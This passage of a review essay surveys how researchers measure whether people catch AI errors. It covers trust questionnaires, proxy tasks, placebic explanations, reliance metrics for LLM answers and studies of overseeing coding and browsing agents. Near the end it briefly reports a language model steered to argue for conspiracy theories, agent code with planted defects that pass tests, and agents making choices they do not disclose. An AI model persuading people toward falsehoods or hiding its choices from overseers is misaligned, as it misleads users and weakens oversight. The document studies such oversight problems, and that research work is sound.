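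The rates also give a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so people with only the explanation were about as good as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones, but were much more inclined to accept an answer. This is a rough estimate, since d′ is unstable when a rate is as high as 98%, but it makes sense. Although the language model had instructions to justify every answer, its explanations sometimes included objections to a wrong one, so readers could catch that error without the article. When an explanation supported a wrong answer, they had nothing to check it against.

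In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, all participants could search the web. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked them to judge whether sentences written by AI were accurate, with varying amounts of help from a fact-checking model. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence. The model classified only 60% of them correctly.

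Showing raters the model's search results and verbatim quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. In a later round, when raters were more practised and did better unaided, the quotations no longer made a clear difference and the fullest version of the assistant lowered their accuracy. Practised raters may have become good enough at finding evidence that the quotations saved them little work.

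### Whether an experiment should let people check

The same explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on what else participants know and can look up. If they have only the explanation, the experiment measures what people can learn from it. If they can also consult a source or their own knowledge, it measures how well they catch errors with all the information available to them, which is a different construct. There are good reasons to study both.

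Studies have reason to prevent participants from using other knowledge, because it can hide the effect of the explanation. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study who already knew an answer could judge the AI's answer without any explanation. A study with many such participants will record caught errors that the explanations did not help anyone catch. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used artificial curves for this reason.

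In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) invented aliens with their own tastes in food and their own medicines. Participants saw the circumstances, a set of rules describing one alien's preferences, and a recommended meal, then said whether the meal fitted the rules. No participant could know more about the alien than another, so the researchers could study how longer or more complicated rules slowed people down.

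Narayanan and colleagues call this task verification, but participants checked only whether the recommendation followed from the explanation. If the rules were wrong about the alien, a meal could fit them and still be a bad choice. The researchers say that spotting a system's real mistakes ultimately matters most, and that they chose the simpler task because spotting real mistakes requires all participants to have similar knowledge of the world.

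One argument for letting participants check the AI's predictions is that real users usually can. A doctor can order another test, and a shopper can look at the reviewer's other reviews. The alien argument gives a more basic reason, which is that an explanation computed from the model can't help participants recognise its errors if they know nothing about the task and have no way to learn the true answers. If an experiment removes all such knowledge, its design guarantees that explanations won't help participants detect errors.

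Researchers can vary the explanation and the source separately, giving some people only the explanation, some only the source, some both and some neither. If the explanation helps only alongside the source, it is helping people check the prediction. The source-only group is essential because without it, researchers would credit the explanation for finding errors that people would have found by reading the source. Researchers also need to record time, since error rates don't show whether people work faster. In Irons and colleagues' study, the three paragraphs saved people nearly 13 seconds per correct judgement.

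Recording whether people want to check the AI's answer also helps. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Someone who chooses more research has neither accepted nor rejected the verdict, so they don't fit any of the usual four counts. Counting that choice as a rejection would credit people with catching errors they only suspected, while counting it as an acceptance would penalise them for what may be the most sensible response to an answer they can't yet judge.

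## Questionnaires and simplified tasks as substitutes

To count the errors people catch, a researcher needs cases with known answers, a model that gets enough of them wrong, and a lot of participants. Asking people whether they trust the model takes a minute, so many studies rely on questionnaires about trust, satisfaction or how well people feel they understand. Others use a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output, which is cheaper to run than a study of real decisions and makes people pay attention to the explanation.

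Suh and colleagues found human studies in only 0.7% of explainability papers. Many of those studies amounted to asking participants "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or having them choose between the new method and an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers with human studies didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", a common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included a user evaluation.

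A substitute is useful only if it agrees with the measure it replaces, a property called convergent validity. A designer choosing between two explanations needs the substitute to rank them in the same order as a test of error detection would. A correlation across people between the two measures isn't enough. Careful readers may both rate explanations higher and catch more errors, even if everyone catches fewer errors with the explanation they rate higher.

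Trust is also an awkward substitute because a trust rating covers all of a model's predictions at once, whereas catching errors requires treating wrong predictions differently from right ones. Someone who comes to trust a model more will probably accept more of its answers, right or wrong, which changes their response bias rather than their sensitivity.

### The same plates of food, two different questions

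Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both kinds of substitute against real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong about six of the 24. Participants saw one kind of explanation for half the plates and another kind for the rest:

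- **Examples** (the paper calls these inductive explanations) were four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar.
- **Ingredients** (deductive explanations) were a list of the main foods the AI had recognised.

Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. The AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce in one case, and apples and beets for avocados and bacon in another.

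In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people analysed in that experiment, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI. The table covers people who saw explanations.

| | Predicting the AI, with examples | Predicting the AI, with ingredients | Deciding, with examples | Deciding, with ingredients |
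|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

When people did the proxy task of predicting the AI's decisions, they trusted and preferred the AI with examples, but their accuracy was 64% with either examples or ingredients. When they made their own decisions, they trusted and preferred the AI with ingredients, but caught 15 percentage points more of the AI's errors with examples (p = 0.01). The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

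People did accept more recommendations from the AI they rated higher on trust. The published averages imply that they accepted about 74% of recommendations that came with ingredients and 68% of those that came with examples. As a result, they accepted more of the more trusted AI's mistakes and slightly more of its correct answers, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

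People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they were more accurate (74% against 68%). A designer who relied on the questionnaire would therefore have been right to add explanations, but would have chosen the kind that let more errors through.

The proxy task may not have measured much understanding. Participants scored 64%, but they would have scored 75% by always giving the true answer, which was on the screen.

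### Effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues think the results reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of effort. Predicting the AI's decisions made people study the explanations. They rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). People making their own decisions could skip the explanations, and the researchers suspect that many found the ingredient lists too much work and accepted the recommendation. People may also have thought the AI was more competent because its explanations were harder to follow.

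This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. The paper reports no reading times, and it gives ratings of mental effort only for the proxy task. The explanations also differed a little between the tasks. When people made their own decisions, the text above the examples or ingredients stated whether they reached the fat threshold, which may have made the ingredient lists more persuasive.

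The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same decisions in person while saying what they were thinking. Eight preferred the examples, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. They were making real decisions, but their preferences matched those of the people doing the proxy task.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. If so, asking people to think aloud to learn how they use explanations may change how they use them. The evidence is weak, because the group was small and graduate students may prefer examples even when they work in silence. To test the idea, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign people to think aloud or work in silence.

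Answering questions can also change how people answer later ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a study in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. A questionnaire given before the test would have recorded the higher ratings.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People may rate an explanation highly just because one was given. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copy machine if they could go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the reason was being in a rush, and 93% if it was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

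Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared real and empty explanations using a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They divided 30 people into three groups, who got no explanations, real ones or empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On four of the five statements about trust, the median rating was the same for empty and real explanations. On the fifth, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

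The participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. The scenario allowed for salad if avoiding it would affect the result too much, so the salad wasn't clearly a mistake. But four people put the recommendation ahead of the mother's tastes after reading explanations that gave them no new reason to.

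Shymanski and colleagues used a larger sample and an objective test. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, learning the right answer after each one, and then did ten more without help. During practice, a third of them also read explanations with useful information, a third read ones without any, and the rest read no explanations.

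People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. In the test, however, those who had read useful explanations chose ages closer to the best ones than those who had read empty explanations (p = 0.003). People who had read empty explanations did no better than people who had read none. This shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a difference in learning. It is weaker evidence about catching AI errors, because the test measured how well people had learned the task and included no AI advice to accept or reject.

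Empty explanations don't always raise trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither random nor real explanations increased people's stated trust in a classifier. Both kinds lowered it when the classifier was right 97% of the time and made no difference when it was right 3% of the time. People may be harder to reassure once they have seen how often a system is right.

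How an explanation looks can affect how accurate people think a model is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A model that is usually right, but for reasons people find strange, would therefore get lower trust ratings than its performance deserves.

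### A placebo and a latent ability

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did so with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person made ten comparisons between two models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For one listing, they saw each model's prediction, how far off it was, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most to the model. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

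The researchers trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and they tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right choice. Some participants saw the weights of simple linear models (ridge and lasso). Others saw SHAP scores for a different kind of model. The placebo was a chart of random numbers. The table gives the share of right choices for models with 19 and 27 features.

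| Bar chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw charts of random numbers with the 27-feature models were right 60.2% of the time, even though the charts contained no information about which model was better. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned that this could mislead. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, almost exactly how people with random charts scored. SHAP's best result was nearly 20 points better than guessing but 9 points better than the random charts, and the ridge weights did 13 points worse than the random charts.

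But each method was also tested with its own pair of models, and some pairs differed much more in accuracy than others. With 27 features, the New York and Los Angeles models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 in the SHAP condition, and 0.61 and 0.46 in the ridge condition. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better. SHAP's best result may therefore partly reflect an easier choice. The accuracy gap can't fully explain it, though, because the SHAP models with 19 features were also far apart (0.63 and 0.43), and people did little better than guessing.

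Dinu and colleagues don't treat the share of right choices as interpretability itself. Like the apartment researchers, they hold that nobody can measure it directly. They infer a latent "ability to interpret" with a model from educational testing:

probability of a right choice = logit⁻¹(person's ability + easiness of the comparison + other effects)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other effects include the type of explanation, the number of features shown and the person's education. Splitting scores up this way shows how much they depend on the people, the particular listings and the explanations. The listings mattered more than almost anything else, so an experiment with ten other listings might have ranked the explanations differently.

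The formula doesn't identify the ability being measured, because participants get credit for picking the model with the smaller error whether or not they looked at the bars. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they measured only whether novices could pick the more accurate of two models from ranked features. That is also a proxy for error detection, since a person may know which model is better overall without knowing which of its predictions are wrong.

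They also found no sign that showing fewer features helped, and they contrast this with the apartment experiments, in which people were best at predicting a model with two features. But they changed only the number of bars people saw, whereas the apartment researchers changed the number of features the model used, so the two results don't conflict.

### Three kinds of measure, three verdicts

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaires, tasks and computed scores in one study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* Their 166 participants had degrees and a background in information technology. Each saw heatmaps from either Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces the edges of important features.

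In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three images of one kind of object, with heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind of object, then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also computed seven scores for the heatmaps, including the deletion test and how much of the highlighting fell on the object.

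| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong answers about the six images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which the method did best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

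The ratings did not differ significantly between methods, people did best with Grad-CAM, and Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed scores. A researcher who ran only one part of the study could have recommended either method or concluded that the choice didn't matter, depending on the part.

The disagreement is mild, because the ratings only didn't show that Grad-CAM was better, whereas with the plates of food they had favoured a worse method. Grad-CAM's advantage was small enough that people may not have noticed it, and for the six images it was statistically clear only against LIME. Some of the advantage may have come from the display, since Grad-CAM's heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photo, LIME's over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation's over none. The original photo was always on the screen, but people using the other methods had to match the explanation to it by eye.

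Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for objects whose heatmaps had better computed scores. For most scores, people's estimates were worse for objects with better scores under at least one of the three methods. Only the deletion test and the overlap with the object were never significantly associated with worse estimates. Even these two results are uncertain, because there were only 12 kinds of object and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between objects. For instance, if the classifier's accuracy was hard to guess for cluttered photos, any score affected by clutter would appear to be related to how well people estimated accuracy.

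### What ratings are good for

Questionnaires are still useful. Kares and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and asking people is a reasonable way to find out whether they have it. They call user studies indispensable for learning about trust and satisfaction, which computed scores can't capture. A hospital may also care whether its doctors find a system tolerable to work with, even if this doesn't affect the errors they catch.

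Ratings may also predict whether people use a system. An explanation can't help doctors catch errors if they dislike it and stop reading it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* concludes that such ratings should complement performance measures rather than replace them.

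The experiments here provide little evidence on whether people who trust an AI more choose to use it more often, because participants couldn't choose to work without it. Researchers could test this by letting people decide whether to open the AI's advice, then comparing how often they opened it with their trust ratings. If people who gave higher ratings opened it more often, a trust rating would be a useful measure for an AI that is much more accurate than its users.

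But high ratings can also encourage people to use a system that misleads them. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed its bias. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked people to compare pairs of written answers from systems that look up sources before responding. The answer people trusted more was not always the better one. Ratings of confidence in the apartment experiments and of understanding in Baer and colleagues' study were also poor guides to how well people did.

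A company could still use a questionnaire to narrow down a long list of designs if it first tested a few of them and found that the ratings ranked them in the same order as the number of errors people caught. The people in that test would have to make the real decision, because in the food experiments people's preferences changed with the question they had to answer. Ratings from people who had only predicted the AI's output would have been a poor guide even to which explanations decision-makers would like.

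## Accepting answers written in free text

In the food experiments, the AI gave one of two answers about each plate. A language model would more likely write a paragraph saying that the plate holds churros with chocolate, that churros are fried, and that fat therefore makes up about 40% of the nutrients. A reader could believe the first two claims and doubt the third, rephrase the answer with a different figure, or ask the model to look again. To count accepted errors, a researcher has to decide which of these readers accepted the answer, and whether an answer with one false claim out of three counts as wrong.

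### Turning paragraphs back into verdicts

The usual solution is to ask a question with two possible answers and ignore the rest of the text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups of 16 each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether it was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

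The table gives the share of claims people judged correctly. The columns separate the claims by ChatGPT's verdict, even for the groups that never saw it.

| What participants saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

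People with explanations were about as accurate overall as people with passages (74% against 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People who saw only the claim got 51% of the same claims wrong, so ChatGPT didn't cause all of these errors. The 14-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence that the explanations misled people.

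Arguments on both sides seem to have helped people when ChatGPT was wrong and hurt them somewhat when it was right. But this group never saw ChatGPT's verdict, unlike the people who read two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Their 56% shows how well they judged difficult claims, not how well they resisted bad advice.

Scoring only the verdict also hides partial errors. One claim said that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A participant could be wrong about the moons and still get full marks. The researchers scored ChatGPT the same way, so an explanation that reached the right verdict through an invented fact counted as correct, and a reader who believed the invented fact counted as a success.

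### When the explanation is part of the answer

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, whereas a classifier's explanation is optional. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the reasons from the answers by varying whether responses included an explanation. They also varied whether responses included three links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers told participants that the responses came from a model called Theta, but had prepared them all in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta's answers were wrong on half of the questions.

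The d′ values are calculated from the published averages.

| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. This fits the researchers' conclusion that explanations increased reliance whether or not Theta was right. By contrast, sources shown without an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

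The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers usually matched what people already believed. The experiment didn't record people's answers before they saw Theta's, so we can't tell from the 78.2% how many people Theta misled.

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, though sources presumably help by letting people check the answer. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. So even people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources language models give.

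Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Si and colleagues had also found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly overruling ChatGPT.

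This comparison is less controlled than the others. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions. No correct answer came with a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected correct answers that did. Readers also won't have this clue when a model makes a mistake without contradicting itself.

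### Accepting part of the advice

Researchers can measure partial acceptance of numerical answers with the weight of advice, as in the apartment experiments. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) applied this measure to 400 people's estimates of the number of beans in two jars. The same people also answered two logic questions from the law school admission test. Both tasks used a two-step design with advice from GPT-4o. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

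The researchers tested three ways to make people more careful. One added a disclaimer that readers should verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so readers had to work it out from the reasoning.

They scored the logic questions by relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but broadened the second measure. They also counted it as correct self-reliance when a person kept a wrong first answer after receiving advice that was wrong in a different way. The broader measure therefore covers cases like the birdwatcher's.

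| Advice on logic questions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The last column shows the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. All three changes led people to follow bad advice less often. With highlighting or a missing answer, they also seemed to follow good advice less often, and only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues conclude that such changes reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. The disclaimer is a weak exception, because it was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of the ratio and is based on two questions.

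The ratio is also a questionable measure of success. A person who followed 4% of good advice and 2% of bad advice would score 2, higher than any group in the experiment, despite ignoring almost all of the model's advice.

For the jars, the researchers tried three thresholds for how far people must move towards the advice before it counts as reliance. The last two columns compare unchanged advice with advice that left out the final figure.

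| What counts as relying | Share of estimates | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any move towards the advice | 79.7% | 0.91 → 0.67 | 0.15 → 0.43 |
| Moving more than halfway | 60.7% | 0.80 → 0.45 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| Adopting it almost entirely | 32.7% | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.68 → 0.67 |

Leaving out the number nearly tripled the rate at which people resisted bad advice under the loosest definition of resistance, but had no effect under the strictest. People without a number to copy also had to do some arithmetic before they could adopt the advice exactly, so the strict definition partly measures their arithmetic. Answers written as paragraphs have no natural scale from 0 to 1, so researchers have more of these choices to make.

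Another way to capture partial acceptance is to ask people how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people this question about answers from three language models. They compared people's estimates with each model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

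To measure discrimination, they used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people reading the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these values correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for their readers. Readers therefore missed most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

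Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers selected only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would react to a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

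In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording did not make people's final answers more accurate. People seldom had a better answer than the model's. When they replaced its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A person may suspect an error and still submit the model's answer because they have no alternative. A probability rating records that suspicion, but a false acceptance rate based on final answers does not.

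### Asking again

In ordinary use, a reader who has doubts can reply. Most experiments prevent this because a live model would make different mistakes for different people. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question but never answered it. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% wrote one after an answer without an explanation, and 28.2% after an answer with one. The figures for wrong answers were similar. This method lets researchers count how many people want to ask more, but the experiment still had to score these people as accepting or rejecting the answer.

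The researchers had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and the person's final answer matched it in nine of them. When participants repeated the tasks with suggestions for challenging ChatGPT, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. In two of the three cases where someone corrected a mistake, ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time, so it is hard to tell from the improved score whether the person caught the error or just accepted a better reply.

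Asking a model again can itself change its answer, for better or worse. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested what models do when a user challenges an answer. One kind of challenge corrected up to 62.1% of wrong answers to answerable questions, while another mostly produced new wrong answers. On questions that had no answer, GPT abandoned 10% to 14% of its correct responses.

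When people have a long conversation with a model, researchers can measure how their beliefs change instead of whether they accept particular answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model could move average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

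The results looked better when participants wrote mock social media posts. Arguing against the theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while arguing for it had little effect. Whether people count as having accepted the falsehood therefore depends on whether researchers measure what people believe or what they pass on.

### Proposals for new measures

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls measuring reliance by whether people accept or reject an output "an approximation", because someone who accepts an output may have already agreed with it. Comparing people's first and final answers helps, but it requires a single decision and a clear division between the person's contribution and the model's. Drafting a letter with a language model over ten messages may involve neither.

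They propose several additions. The last column gives a weakness of each.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much of the model's draft the user changed | Correcting a wrong date is a tiny edit, while polishing the style is a large one |
| Acceptance by component | Which claims or suggestions the user kept | One wrong claim may matter more than ten correct ones |
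| Adoption over a session | How reliance changes from one message to the next | Users may take up an idea in their own words |
| Verification behaviour | Whether users open sources or ask questions | Users may check the wrong thing |
| Outcomes | Whether users achieved their goal, possibly weeks later | The result may have other causes |

The proposal to judge reliance by outcomes is the most ambitious, since it could cover career advice or emotional support, which have no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and under-reliance as failing without the model when relying on it would have worked.

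Only the second definition depends on what would have happened otherwise. Under the first, a job applicant who follows excellent advice but loses out to a stronger candidate would count as over-relying, even if ignoring the advice would have made things worse. Guo and colleagues objected to this kind of judgement by hindsight, and it is more of a problem here because so much besides the advice affects who gets a job.

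### Catching an agent's errors

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or using websites, and hands over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They had no button for rejecting the work, so to catch an error they had to repair it.

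In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 tasks with hidden defects:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
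| Made a check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

People repaired two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39%). Counting any check of the agent's work as careful oversight would give a rate of 92%. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't recognize what it meant. Confidence was also a poor guide, since people rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

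After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then made extra checks about as often as before, but repaired 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. Their checks may have been better aimed, but they had also learned that the agent's code could be wrong despite passing the tests. The stages cover only tasks with a defect, so it's unclear whether participants also became more suspicious of correct code. Repair rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% to 75%.

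People seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Sometimes the standard for a correct result also changes while the agent works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. Some participants changed their request partway through, and the researchers adjusted their scoring to match. One participant noticed an error in a list of tuna recipes but decided it was acceptable. A fixed answer key would count this as a missed error, even though the participant had noticed it.

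In the last of these studies, twelve participants used a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The sample was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. In an earlier study, people who wrongly approved an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

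An agent can also make choices that the finished work doesn't reveal, such as filling a gap in the instructions with a guess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) therefore measures whether a monitor identifies important choices that the agent didn't disclose and finds the evidence a user would need to verify them. It tests monitors rather than users, so it doesn't show whether people would act on what the monitors find.

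Software projects record some forms of acceptance automatically. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. These rates don't show whether the suggestions developers turned down were good or bad. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 code changes proposed by agents, but notes that someone may have read the code without leaving a comment.

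*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces later bugs back to the code changes that introduced them. It found mostly no significant difference between changes by agents and changes by people. This measure counts errors that nobody caught at the time, whether or not anyone formally approved the code, but it misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

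## Whether experimental results hold in real use

Bug histories record what happened in ordinary work, but most of the evidence on accepted errors comes from experiments. Participants typically judge a short series of cases for a small fee, and the model is often wrong on a quarter to half of them. People may act differently when mistakes are rare, when they know the work well, or after months of using a system, so the false acceptance rate in a hospital or a marketplace may be very different.

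### When mistakes are rare

Researchers make models err often because they need enough errors to measure how well people detect them. Someone who judges 50 predictions from a model that is wrong 2% of the time will see about one mistake. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, by contrast, the AI's list of ten suggestions left out the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases.

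Rare AI mistakes are probably harder to catch, since people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

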